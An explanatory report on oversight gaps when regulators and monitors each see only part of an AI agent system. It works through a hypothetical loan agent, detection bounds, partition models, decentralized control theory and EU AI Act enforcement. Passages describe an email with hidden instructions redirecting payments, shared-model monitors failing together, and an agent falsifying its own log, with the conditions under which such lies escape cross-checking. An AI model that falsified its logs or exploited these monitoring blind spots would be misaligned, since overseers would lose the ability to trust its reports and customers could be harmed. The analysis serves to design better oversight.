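# Oversight gaps when no single overseer sees the whole AI system

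## Who oversees an AI system and what each overseer can see

Several organisations and software tools usually monitor an AI system at the same time. Regulators enforce data protection, financial, consumer and competition law against the companies behind it, and some governments have added a regulator for AI itself. The companies also run their own automated checks. Each of these overseers monitors only part of the system. An oversight gap is a harm, or a route to one, that none of them can detect and stop, and it can exist even when they all do their jobs well.

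*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping an AI agent's activity visible so that the people responsible for it can interpret what is happening and intervene. An overseer here is any body or tool that watches an AI system and can raise an alarm or act. It may be a regulator, an auditor, a team inside a company, or a monitor. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks an AI system's outputs and actions. An overseer's partial view is the part of the system's data, behaviour or effects that it can observe. A joined view is what somebody can learn by comparing several partial views.

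### An agent that reads email, compares loans and pays

A hypothetical money-management company offers its customers a personal AI agent, software that carries out tasks for them instead of only answering questions. A customer connects an email account and a bank account. The agent reads the email, finds a car repair bill that the customer cannot cover this month, compares loans, applies for one, accepts the terms and pays the garage.

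Real products are not far from this. In November, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), through which four UK regulators coordinate, published a joint letter to ministers about personal AI agents and what the regulators expect of firms that bring them to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, gives Meta's Muse as an example. Research for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) suggests that one in five UK adults, or about 11 million people, would probably let an AI act on its own towards goals set in advance. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will later do, but some people already rely on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *The Mills Review*, a study of retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, that about 26% of people trust a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT to advise them on money.

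Such an agent is hard to oversee partly because it combines separate steps, which DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the "bundling" of actions. One agent might pull personal data from several sources, compare products, accept terms, start a payment and pass data to third parties, rapidly or in parallel, without the user experiencing each step as a separate decision. Someone doing this by hand would have paused between steps and might have noticed that a well-known lender was missing from the comparison. The agent removes those pauses, but the boundaries between overseers still follow the separate steps.

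### The layers of the system

The product has four layers. The bottom layer is a general-purpose AI model, which can be used for many tasks and which many companies build into their products. Its maker is a provider, the usual term for a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market.

Above the model sits the application. This includes what engineers call scaffolding, the software that coordinates data going into and out of the model, and the memory in which the agent keeps past interactions. The money-management company wrote the application and runs it for customers, which makes it the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. (A company that builds its own application on someone else's model can be provider and deployer at once.)

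The third layer is the tools the agent uses to reach the outside world: an email connection, a loan-comparison service, a lender's application form, and a payment service. The users are the last layer, and their role varies considerably. Mills describes a spectrum from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, to the observer, who lets it act continuously within agreed limits and watches the outcomes. The loan customer is near the observer end, where Mills expects accountability to be harder to trace.

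A different company may run each layer, and a fault in one layer can show up in another. If the comparison service leaves out half the market, the model will reason correctly from an incomplete list and the customer will get a confident recommendation based on it. DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which model providers, system providers and deployers each hold part of the accountability. The application may also contain several agents that pass work to each other. In one of DRCF's examples, the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food.

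### What reaches each overseer

One AI product can concern many authorities. DRCF considers a retailer's AI assistant that recommends products, arranges refunds and may offer store credit, and concludes that it could fall within the remits of all four member regulators at once. *From principles to practice* (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025) lists five kinds of authority with a stake in the AI-driven distribution of financial services: financial supervisors, data protection authorities, competition agencies, telecommunications authorities and intellectual property offices. A reasonable list for the loan agent has seven overseers, four of them public.

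- A data protection authority can ask what personal data the agent takes and why, and can demand the company's records and risk assessments. It learns that the agent reads email with the customer's consent. It has no view of interest rates and no particular reason to want one.
- A financial regulator can examine the lender's prices, sales and complaints, and those of the money-management company where its activities need a licence. The customer's email never reaches it, and neither does the text that passed through the model.
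- A consumer and competition authority looks at what the company tells its customers. UK guidance, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises it, expects comparison services to disclose how much of the market they cover, how they rank results and what links they have with suppliers. The authority can also pose as a shopper. But a test account has an empty inbox, so the authority gets the ranking that the agent produces for someone it knows nothing about.
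- An AI-specific regulator, where one exists, receives technical documentation, test results and reports of serious incidents. These describe the system in general, or on its worst days. An ordinary Tuesday's loans are not in them.
- The model maker's monitor checks the text that goes into and comes out of the model. It could catch an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to send money elsewhere. Once the output leaves the model the monitor loses the thread, and it never receives the rate that the lender finally charged.
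- The deployer's logs record which tools the agent called, in what order, what the customer approved and which loan came back. In this example they hold no email text, and they cannot show why the comparison service ranked the lenders as it did.
- The bank sees money arrive and leave, and can block a payment. It may not know that software gave the instruction. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA wants firms to have a way of recognising an agent when one contacts them, to know what the customer has consented to, and to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent orders.

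So the bank and the money-management company both know that the customer has a new loan, but nobody on the list holds both the email behind it and the rate the customer ended up paying. This separation is partly deliberate, because data protection law, as DRCF explains it, allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A company that kept every email in case an overseer wanted it later would create a privacy problem.

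### The regulator's view and the monitor's view

Regulators work mostly from documents, inspections, complaints and incident reports. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes current regulatory oversight as mainly retrospective and based on information and analysis that the regulated firm supplies. The firm's reports will therefore tend to omit harms it has not measured. Complaints come from outside the firm, but customers complain only if they know that something went wrong. The loan customer may not have known, since they got a loan and paid the garage. Regulators do, however, have legal powers that no monitor has, and they can compare firms.

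A monitor works from messages, actions and accounts, often while the agent is still running. The records that DRCF lists include logs of user interactions and reasoning steps, traces of which agent performed each action, and counts of how often people use the system. A company can use these records to stop a payment before it is sent. The records are detailed but cover only the company's own systems, and a monitor checks for the problems its designers anticipated.

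Oversight also gets harder as the number of agents grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies two problems, volume and legibility. More agents produce more actions and messages, and the behaviour that matters is spread across their interactions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when agents delegate to each other in a chain, the intermediate outputs are not shown individually to a human. It also finds no validated method for judging whether oversight keeps up with risk along such a chain.

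One response is to give regulators something closer to the monitor's view. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that human reviewers will need real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, possibly with authority to suspend the system, and accepts that this is feasible only with automation. But Borgogno and Perrazzelli argue that authorities lag well behind private firms in expertise, computing power and data, so they may not understand the logs they can access. Industry respondents also told DRCF that monitoring every step of a multi-agent decision is difficult in practice, and that they would prefer oversight to focus on outputs and outcomes. They have a fair point about the burden of monitoring, but checking outcomes works less well for the loan agent, because an expensive loan looks normal unless somebody knows what the same customer should have been able to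 get.

### Four kinds of gap

A remit gap exists where no overseer has legal authority over the matter. The agent might only explain and rank loans in conversation, leaving the customer to apply alone. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), the FCA draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. Mills warns that general-purpose AI applications may shape financial decisions without clearly undertaking any regulated activity, so that regulatory protections do not cover their influence.

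The width of this gap is debatable. Financial advice can itself need authorisation, consumer law may offer redress in some cases that financial regulation does not reach, and the four UK regulators in the DRCF explain how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Where the gap is real, somebody has to change the law or settle what it already covers, because better data will not close it.

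A visibility gap arises when an overseer has the authority to act but doesn't receive the information it needs. Suppose the model maker updates its model and the loan agent starts to favour longer repayment terms. The financial regulator can question the money-management company about its sales, but nobody tells it that the model changed, or that several other companies' agents run on the same one. Mills expects regulators to have limited visibility of this kind of concentration, possibly until a disruption exposes it. Firms do not always come forward either. In a letter to ministers, which Loosemore quotes, the regulators complain that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The remedy is to get the information to the regulator through a duty to report, a right to inspect or access to the logs. Wider legal powers over lending would not provide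 that information.

The compositional blind spot is harder to notice. Each piece of evidence is visible to some overseer, but the harm shows only when the pieces are combined, and nobody combines them. For example, the agent might read an email about a redundancy and mark the customer's request to the comparison service as urgent. The service sends urgent requests to lenders that approve quickly, charge more and pay the service a commission. The customer consented to the email access, the company disclosed the commission, the interest rate is lawful, and the payments go through on time. Each overseer finds its own part in order, yet customers whose email reveals trouble pay more than similar customers whose email does not.

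Some evidence supports this concern beyond the invented case. DRCF warns that interactions across a network of agents can cause harm even when no single agent looks problematic. It cites experiments in which AI agents converged on inflated prices without being told to collude. Those results come from simulations and controlled settings, so they show that the pattern is possible but give little indication of how common it is. Mills likewise expects finance as a whole to show patterns across firms that no individual firm can see.

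Someone has to match records across overseers to remove the blind spot, because sending each overseer more of what it already receives would not. Matching usually requires a linking identifier, a shared label for a person, agent, model or incident.

An action gap can remain even after overseers combine what they see. Analysts from the bank and the money-management company compare notes and find the steering, but nobody is responsible for acting on it. The bank has no grounds to block payments that are in order. The company regards the ranking as the comparison service's responsibility. The financial regulator and the consumer authority each assume that the other will lead. At this stage, the overseers need an agreed lead with the power to suspend the agent and a deadline for deciding whether to use it, rather than more evidence.

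### Why combining the views creates a new risk

The most direct way to obtain a joined view is to put the emails, loans and payments in one database and have one agency read it, perhaps with one monitor that has access to every account. That would deal with the compositional blind spot and much of the visibility gap. It would also create a single point of failure, a component whose breach, outage, error or capture disables the whole arrangement. A thief who got into the database would have the customers' emails, debts and account details together. If the database went down, every overseer that relied on it would lose its view of the system. A company that wanted regulators to ignore a problem would have to persuade only one agency.

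Having several overseers does not guarantee safety from this either. Mills notes that when many firms rely on the same AI model provider, an outage, a security breach or a drop in the model's quality could affect them all at once. Similarly, if the bank, the deployer and the regulator all run monitors built on one general-purpose model, a message that deceives one monitor may well deceive the other two. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several overseers fail together because they depend on the same thing.

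Keeping overseers' views separate protects privacy and means one can fail without the others failing, but it misses problems that only a comparison would reveal. How serious this drawback is depends on how much the overseers would have to share to avoid it. To detect the steering in the loan example, they need to know only whether customers whose email shows financial distress pay more than otherwise similar customers. That requires sharing much less than everyone's emails and debts.

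## How harm can stay invisible when every partial view looks normal

The steering in the loan example depends on a link between two facts about the same customer, each held by a different overseer. In a simplified version with 1,000 users and two regulators, we can work out exactly what each regulator can detect and how much they would have to compare to find the harm.

### Two worlds with the same totals

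Suppose the agent read health-related email in 500 users' inboxes, which the data protection authority can establish from the company's records. The agent also showed a costly loan to 500 users, which the financial regulator can establish from sales records. A lender paid for exactly 500 showings, so the total would be 500 whichever users saw the loan.

In the harmless world, the agent ignores health email when it chooses who sees the costly loan.

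| Harmless world | Saw the costly loan | Did not see it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read health email | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Agent read no health email | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the harmful world, the agent shows the costly loan to exactly those users whose health email it has read, perhaps because people worried about medical treatment compare fewer offers.

| Harmful world | Saw the costly loan | Did not see it | Total |
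|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read health email | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Agent read no health email | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The data protection authority sees only the right-hand column, and the financial regulator sees only the bottom row. These totals are the same in both worlds. Given the totals, the number of users in the top-left cell can be any whole number from 0 to 500, and that number determines the other three cells. The regulators' figures are therefore consistent with 501 different tables.

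More detail of the same kind would not help the financial regulator. Even with the names of all 500 users who saw the loan, it would not know which of them had health email.

### How much a detector can learn from what it sees

Statisticians measure how far apart two worlds look to an observer with the total variation distance. Let P(x) be the probability of observing x in the harmless world and Q(x) the probability of observing it in the harmful world. Then

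TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The same number is also the most that the probability of any set of observations can differ between the two worlds. It is 0 when the worlds look identical to the observer and 1 when no observation can occur in both.

This distance limits every possible detector. A detector raises an alarm for some set A of observations. Its true-positive rate, the chance of an alarm in the harmful world, is Q(A). Its false-positive rate, the chance of an alarm in the harmless world, is P(A). The difference Q(A) − P(A) is one of the gaps just described, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them:

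true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

A partly random detector is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the difference between its alarm rates in the harmful and harmless worlds is an average of theirs and obeys the same limit. The best detector reaches the limit by raising an alarm for exactly those observations that are more likely in the harmful world. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies this classical result to AI monitors that read a single transcript. The limit holds however capable the monitor is, but the monitors Xu tested fell well short of it.

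In both worlds, a random user in the financial regulator's view has a 50% chance of having seen the costly loan. The distance between the two distributions is 0, so any alarm the regulator designs will go off equally often in both worlds. A bigger sample does not help, because samples of any size, up to all 1,000 users, have the same distribution in both worlds. The same is true for the data protection authority.

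One user's joined record has four possible values. Each has probability 0.25 in the harmless world, while in the harmful world the probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Each value's probability differs by 0.25 between the two worlds, and half the sum of these differences is 0.5. The best detector flags a user who had both the health email and the loan, or neither. It flags everyone in the harmful world and half of the users in the harmless one.

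One record is weak evidence, but joining even a few makes the evidence much stronger. Ten records drawn at random will all agree in the harmful world, but this happens only about once in a thousand draws in the harmless one. An overseer can therefore usually tell the two worlds apart from ten joined records, but not from 1,000 records examined separately.

Milder steering takes more records to detect. If k is 300 instead of 250, the facts agree for 60% of users and the distance falls to 0.1. Xu shows that for AI systems whose outputs vary at random, detecting a difference of size ε takes a number of repeated runs proportional to 1/ε². The same scaling applies here, so a few hundred joined records would be enough to detect the milder steering with reasonable confidence.

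The example is deliberately extreme because it holds the totals fixed. If steering had raised the number of costly loans from 500 to 600, the financial regulator's own distance would have risen to 0.1, and it could have noticed a problem if it knew what the number should have been. The joined table also has a weakness, because it shows an association but not a cause. People with health email may be older or have lower incomes, and a lender may have lawful reasons to treat them differently. Someone would still have to compare otherwise similar customers, which requires more than two columns of data.

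*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the same pattern occurs in discrimination, where bias audits examine components one at a time and miss discriminatory effects that come from how the components interact. It doesn't count how often regulation fails this way.

### Why pooling alarms does not help

A joint committee that acts on the two regulators' alarms would achieve nothing in this example. Each regulator calculates its alarm from its totals, and the totals are the same in both worlds, so the committee receives the same pair of alarms in both. Whether it acts on either alarm, requires both, or gives one more weight, its decision will be the same in the harmless world as in the harmful one. Making the alarms more sensitive would only produce more false alarms.

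There is an exception. Each regulator could send the committee a yes or no for every named user, and the committee could match the answers. That would rebuild the table. But it would also be a joining of records, with the user's name as the linking identifier, and no longer a pooling of conclusions. (Cryptographic methods can count the overlap without either regulator handing over its list.)

Comparing views two at a time can also miss harm. Suppose a third overseer, a bank, knows which users were overdrawn last month. Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, and in a harmless world each might hold 125 users. In a harmful world, the four combinations with an even number of yeses might hold 250 users each and the others none. In both worlds, any two overseers who compared records would find 250 users in each combination of their two facts. Only comparing all three sets of records would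 reveal the difference. A real commercial scheme would be unlikely to produce exactly this contrived pattern, but the example shows that agreements between pairs of regulators are not guaranteed to be enough.

### Observers as partitions

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes partial views more generally. An observer's partition divides all possible situations into cells, and two situations share a cell when the observer cannot tell them apart. Anything the observer computes from what it perceives, such as a verdict or a flag, must be the same for every situation in a cell, because the input is the same.

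Each situation here is one user's record, and there are four. The data protection authority divides them into two cells, health email and no health email, each containing one user who saw the costly loan and one who did not. The financial regulator also divides them into two cells, but by whether the user saw the loan. The join of the two partitions puts two records in the same cell only if both observers do, so it has four cells, one for each record.

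Under Mahran's Proposition 21, an added monitor increases what a group can distinguish if, and only if, it separates at least one pair of situations that the existing group does not. Suppose a bank joins the two regulators and learns only whether a user took the costly loan. If everyone who saw the loan took it, the bank divides users exactly as the financial regulator does and adds nothing. A tenth copy of a monitor that reads the same text in the same way also adds nothing. A copy may still be useful as a spare, and Mahran accepts that averaging the votes of repeated judges can have some value, but neither benefit comes from distinguishing more situations.

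The join of the overseers' partial views is what logicians call distributed knowledge, which is what a group could work out if its members pooled what they know, even if no member knows it now. A compositional blind spot is distributed knowledge that nobody has pooled.

### Hidden changes and how to expose them

The partition model also explains how individual outcomes can change while a regulator's totals stay the same. The steering can be treated as a set of swaps made to the harmless world. The 250 users with health email who would not have seen the costly loan now see it, and 250 users without health email no longer do. Mahran calls a monitor blind to a change if every detector it could run has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, and proves that this happens exactly when the change leaves the frequency of each of the monitor's cells unchanged. The theorem concerns hidden messages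 in a model's output, but the mathematics applies to any substitution of one record for another. For the financial regulator, 250 users move in each direction, so the frequencies stay the same.

That balance depends on the mix of users. Mahran also proves that a change stays hidden under every possible mix only if it never moves anything out of its cell. The steering does move users between the financial regulator's cells, so a different mix would expose it. The regulator could open 100 test accounts and put health email in every inbox. About 50 of those accounts would see the costly loan in the harmless world, and all 100 would in the harmful world. Because the regulator planted the health email itself, it gets a joined record without asking the data protection authority. The test works only if the regulator guesses which kind of email matters and the agent doesn't recognise the test accounts.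 The data protection authority has no equivalent test within its own view, because the steering never changes whether a user has health email.

### What a system can hide when it writes its own record

Some of the evidence overseers rely on comes from the AI system itself. The loan agent might log an explanation for each recommendation, and if it had something to conceal, it could write a false one. Mahran's Proposition 23 bounds what it could hide this way.

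An overseer compares readings from several sources of evidence, called channels. The agent controls one channel and can make it show anything, while the others show their true readings. The overseer accepts a set of readings only if some possible situation would have produced all of them. Let s be what really happened and s′ a false story that the overseer could tell apart from s if every reading were honest. The agent can pass off s′ as the truth if and only if every channel outside its control reads the same for s and s′, and the channel it controls reads differently.

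The channels the agent doesn't control give the readings that s produces, so the overseer rejects any false story that implies a different reading on any of them. If a false story fits all of those readings, the agent only has to write a log entry that matches it.

Suppose the agent read a customer's health email and then arranged a loan at 29% interest. It cannot get away with logging the rate as 9%, because the lender's contract shows the real rate. But it can falsely log that it never opened the health email, provided that no other channel records which messages it opened. If the email service keeps its own access log and the overseer checks it, the overseer can detect that lie too. Mahran concludes that protection against a channel the system controls comes from adding one it cannot influence. Asking the agent for a longer explanation in the same log adds no independent evidence.

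The bound depends on two demanding conditions. First, the overseer must cross-check the channels, which in the loan example means comparing the lender's, the bank's and the email service's records. Without that check, a false log entry can contradict another record and nobody will notice. Second, the other channels must stay truthful whatever the agent does to its own. If the agent can influence a second channel, or colludes with the monitor behind it, that channel no longer counts as independent, and more lies become possible.

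The wider model is also simplified. Its partitions are exact, its observers remember nothing from one case to the next, and any randomness counts as part of the situation. Real monitors are noisy and may catch a suspicious message on one run and miss it on another. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend smoothly to observers like these.

### Can anyone guarantee that the partial views are enough?

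Control engineers have studied a version of this question since the 1980s, in factories and communication networks. Many of them model a system as a finite-state machine that produces sequences of events. Each observer sees only certain kinds of event. A specification lists which sequences are acceptable.

Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, asked when local supervisors, each with a partial view and limited powers, can enforce a rule about the whole system. Their answer uses a condition called co-observability, which Rudie and Willems (1993) set out in full in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*. A rule is co-observable if, whenever the next event would break it and at least one supervisor can block that event, one of the supervisors able to block it can also tell, from its own observations alone, that the event is unacceptable.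 A supervisor cannot tell this when another history that looks the same to it would make the event acceptable. Supervisors that enforce the rule exactly exist if and only if the rule is co-observable and no event they cannot block can break it.

The loan agent's oversight can easily fail this test. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions to send money to a thief. The bank can block the payment, but the order looks to it like any other. The model maker's monitor can read the instructions, but in this example it cannot block payments. The arrangement is not co-observable because the only overseer able to block the payment cannot distinguish it from a normal one. Giving the monitor the power to block the payment would fix this. So would having the monitor warn the bank, since that would change what the bank observes.

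Co-observability can therefore provide a guarantee, at least for a system that somebody can describe completely. Rudie and Willems found a way to check it for two supervisors in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Without a restriction like the limit to two supervisors, there is most likely no polynomial-time method, according to *Deciding Co-observability is PSPACE-Complete*. It is also not obvious how anyone would write a complete finite-state description of an agent that reads free text. But for each dangerous action an AI system could take, we can still ask who can stop it and whether that overseer can tell when to do so.

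Designing good alarms is hard even in a much smaller problem. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, considered two sensors that cannot communicate with each other. Each takes a reading and sends a yes or a no to a centre that combines them. The designer must decide in advance which readings each sensor will report as a yes. With 20 possible readings per sensor, there are 2⁴⁰ pairs of rules, about a trillion. They proved that finding the best pair is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is NP-complete even when a centre with both raw readings would never make a mistake.

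The problem becomes easy if the two readings are independent within each world. Each sensor then needs only a threshold, and the trillion pairs shrink to 441. But this easy case excludes the harm in the tables above, because the steering consists entirely of the dependence between health email and loans. If the two were independent in both worlds, the totals would determine the joined table, so equal totals would mean equal tables.

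Tsitsiklis and Athans accept that NP-completeness describes the worst case and that typical cases may be easier. They advise allowing some communication that may turn out to be redundant, because working out the minimum can take more work than sending the extra messages. This advice is awkward for regulators because data protection law encourages them to share as little as possible. Still, it suggests that a design should not depend on finding the perfect one-bit alarm.

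Even when the observers send everything they have recorded to one centre, the centre may be unable to tell whether the system behaved acceptably. A specification is jointly observable if the centre can always tell. This fails exactly when a good behaviour and a bad one look the same to every observer. Tripakis proved in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (2001; journal version 2004) that an algorithm can check joint observability for one observer, but that the problem is undecidable for two or more, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and every division of its events.

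If a set of partial views is insufficient, a computer can always prove it by example. It can list pairs of behaviours and look for one good and one bad that match in every record. If such a pair exists, the search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may run forever, and there is no general procedure for certifying that the views are sufficient.

Some individual cases can still be decided. Tripakis, in *Decentralized Observation Problems* (2005), identifies a decidable class of systems, in which neighbouring events can always swap places unless a single observer sees both. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues proved that related properties are decidable when the observers report to a coordinator. They also show how to calculate when the observers must synchronise so that the coordinator detects a violation immediately. Undecidability also depends on behaviours of unlimited length,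 so a regulator reviewing one year of records has a finite problem, though usually an enormous one.

*Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) describes a stricter condition called "at least one can tell". No central body combines the observers' answers. Each observer answers yes, no or don't know, and never answers wrongly, and for every behaviour at least one observer must know. This condition is easier to check, because an algorithm can always decide whether a finite-state system meets it. Regulators who never compare records need something like it, and a compositional blind spot is a case where it fails.

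### One view, the joined view or neither

A single overseer can detect some harms without information from the others. If a lender charges more than the legal maximum, for example, the financial regulator can find this in the lender's contracts. Records from the data protection authority might help to explain who suffered, but the regulator does not need them to detect the overcharging. If the regulator misses it, the likely remedies are better inspections or more staff.

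Other harms, such as the steering, appear only in the joined view. Tripakis gives an example with abstract events that can be adapted to payments. Suppose each customer approval should lead to one payment, and a faulty agent sometimes adds extra payments at the end. The deployer's log contains the approvals and the bank's records contain the payments. Neither overseer can spot the fault from its own records, since any number of approvals or payments could be normal. A centre that receives both numbers only has to check whether they are equal. One-bit alarms from the two overseers would not be enough, however they were designed, because the numbers can grow without limit. The overseers need to exchange counts or linked records, and somebody has to compare them.

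Some harms stay invisible even when overseers combine their records. Suppose an agent must obtain approval before making a payment. If it pays first and obtains approval afterwards, the deployer still logs one approval and the bank still records one payment. Unless the records have timestamps from synchronized clocks, the combined records look the same in either order, so the total variation distance between the two cases is 0. More records of the same kind would not help. The overseers would need a new observation, such as a reliable timestamp or proof of approval that the bank must receive before it pays.

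## How European Union law divides the view

Overseers can compare only the records they obtain, and a public authority's access to records depends on its legal powers. In the European Union, such powers over AI come mainly from the AI Act of 2024. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid arrangement in which the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models and national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on them. For the loan agent, one authority can examine the model and another can examine the application.

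Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The loan agent is high-risk if its provider intends it to make that assessment. If it only searches for loans and fills in forms, it probably isn't high-risk, and the authorities' strongest powers do not apply to it.

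### Who can demand what

| Authority | What it supervises under the AI Act | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office (part of the Commission) | General-purpose AI models and some systems built on them | Documentation, answers to questions, and technical access for its own tests |
| National market surveillance authority | Most other AI systems | For high-risk systems: documentation, training and test data, and source code as a last resort |
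| Financial supervisor | High-risk AI that financial institutions provide or use in their financial services | The same as a market surveillance authority |
| Product-safety authority | High-risk AI in the products it already checks | The same as a market surveillance authority |
| Data protection authority, or a similarly independent body | High-risk AI for policing, border control and justice | The same as a market surveillance authority |
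| Fundamental-rights body, such as an equality body | No systems of its own | Documentation and tests, through the market surveillance authority |

A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products, including AI systems, against EU law after they reach the market. Article 74 of the AI Act, reproduced with this year's changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the authority full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test it. The authority can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that tests and audits based on the provider's own material have not been enough.

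These authorities also have the general powers of EU product law, which include carrying out inspections and buying samples under a cover identity. The Act allows them to do both remotely. A market surveillance authority could therefore open test accounts, put emails about health in their inboxes and see which loans the agent offers.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to appoint at least one market surveillance authority, but Article 74 assigns some systems to existing specialist authorities. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's high-risk AI only if the AI is directly connected with a financial service. A bank's hiring software and its credit scoring therefore fall under different authorities, even if the same model runs both.

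The Act also provides for market surveillance authorities to share some information with other bodies. Once a year, they must report anything that might matter for competition law to the Commission and the national competition authorities. This is slow, because a company can change its software in an afternoon. Those that supervise certain large banks should pass on findings relevant to the banks' soundness to the European Central Bank without delay.

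Under the Act, a fundamental-rights body relies on another authority for information about an AI system. An equality body that suspects the loan agent of discrimination asks the market surveillance authority for the documents, and that authority must get them from the company if it does not have them. If the documents don't show whether the agent discriminated, the equality body can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system, which the market surveillance authority must organise with the equality body's close involvement.

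### How a national authority learns about the model

In the earlier case, a model update makes the loan agent favour longer repayment terms. If the agent is high-risk, the national authority can examine the application, but the cause may be in the model, which is the AI Office's responsibility. Article 75(3) connects the two bodies in four steps.

1. The national authority investigates the high-risk system and tries to obtain the information about the model itself.
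2. If it has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot conclude the investigation, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
3. The AI Office enforces access to the information.
4. Within 30 days, the AI Office gives the national authority whatever it considers relevant to whether the high-risk system complies.

This procedure remedies a visibility gap, and it has a deadline. But the authority has to suspect the model before it can ask, and the procedure would not alert it to the update. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, although the national authority knows more about how the application behaves. In the loan example, a minor change in how the model treats the word "affordable" could look irrelevant to somebody who has not seen the recommendations. Authorities can also use the procedure only for high-risk systems.

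A separate rule covers general-purpose AI systems that organisations can use directly for a high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate the system and tell the other national authorities.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. The adopted version, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It moved oversight of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office and postponed the high-risk rules.

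The AI Office already had supervisory powers over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Now it alone enforces the Act against the providers of these systems, including when the system and the model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also has exclusive responsibility for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

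The rule about shared ownership has exceptions. National authorities keep oversight of AI in products that EU safety law covers, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and systems from police and border authorities. They also oversee the high-risk systems that financial institutions provide as part of their financial services.

The loan agent's supervisor depends on who owns the model, even though the customer faces the same risk in each case. If a money-management company builds the agent on another firm's model, a national authority supervises it. If the model's maker offers an identical agent, the AI Office does. If the maker sells that agent to an unrelated bank, the Act divides oversight between the AI Office, which supervises the maker, and a national authority, which supervises the bank's use of the agent.

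A national authority that suspects a violation in a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. This reduces the risk of an action gap, but the adopted text sets no deadline for finishing the case.

The high-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

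Because of the delay, the powers in the table have little to apply to for now. A national authority can already enforce the Act's bans on certain practices, but until December 2027 the Act does not require a lender to prepare the technical documentation that the authority would want to read. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. For AI agents, much will depend on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

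The Omnibus also rewrote the access rules for fundamental-rights bodies. Their right to information is no longer limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and market surveillance authorities must now cooperate with them. But these bodies must now send their requests through the market surveillance authority, whereas the old text only required them to inform it when they requested documents. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

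### What other EU laws let authorities see

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not the AI is high-risk. A data protection authority can require a company to provide the information it needs for its work, inspect the personal data and ban particular uses of it. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main EU establishment. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

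That authority may see a product before any AI regulator does. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary programme in which companies discuss AI products with the Commission's staff before launch, and reports that these discussions increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. The Commission wants to influence the design while it can still change. However, the programme depends on companies coming forward, and it covers personal data, not the price of credit.

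The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and to pay for independent audits. When a platform contains an AI system, the Omnibus makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examining that system. The European Commission enforces both the platform rules and the AI Act's rules for such systems, so one institution should have an unusually complete view.

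A recital in the Omnibus, which explains the law but is not binding by itself, allows officials to use information from a case under one of these laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A binding article also limits what the AI Office collects in its investigations of AI systems to the purposes of the AI Act. Such limits are reasonable because companies might otherwise face open-ended searches, but two teams in the same institution could each hold part of the evidence and need the company's permission to combine it.

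The Digital Markets Act covers gatekeepers, the largest platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission can demand their data and explanations of their algorithms, and can stop them from ranking their own services above competitors' services. If a gatekeeper owned the comparison service in the loan example, the Commission could use this law to expose a ranking that favoured the gatekeeper's own products, but that would not show whose email had revealed financial distress.

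### Late appointments and a crowded map

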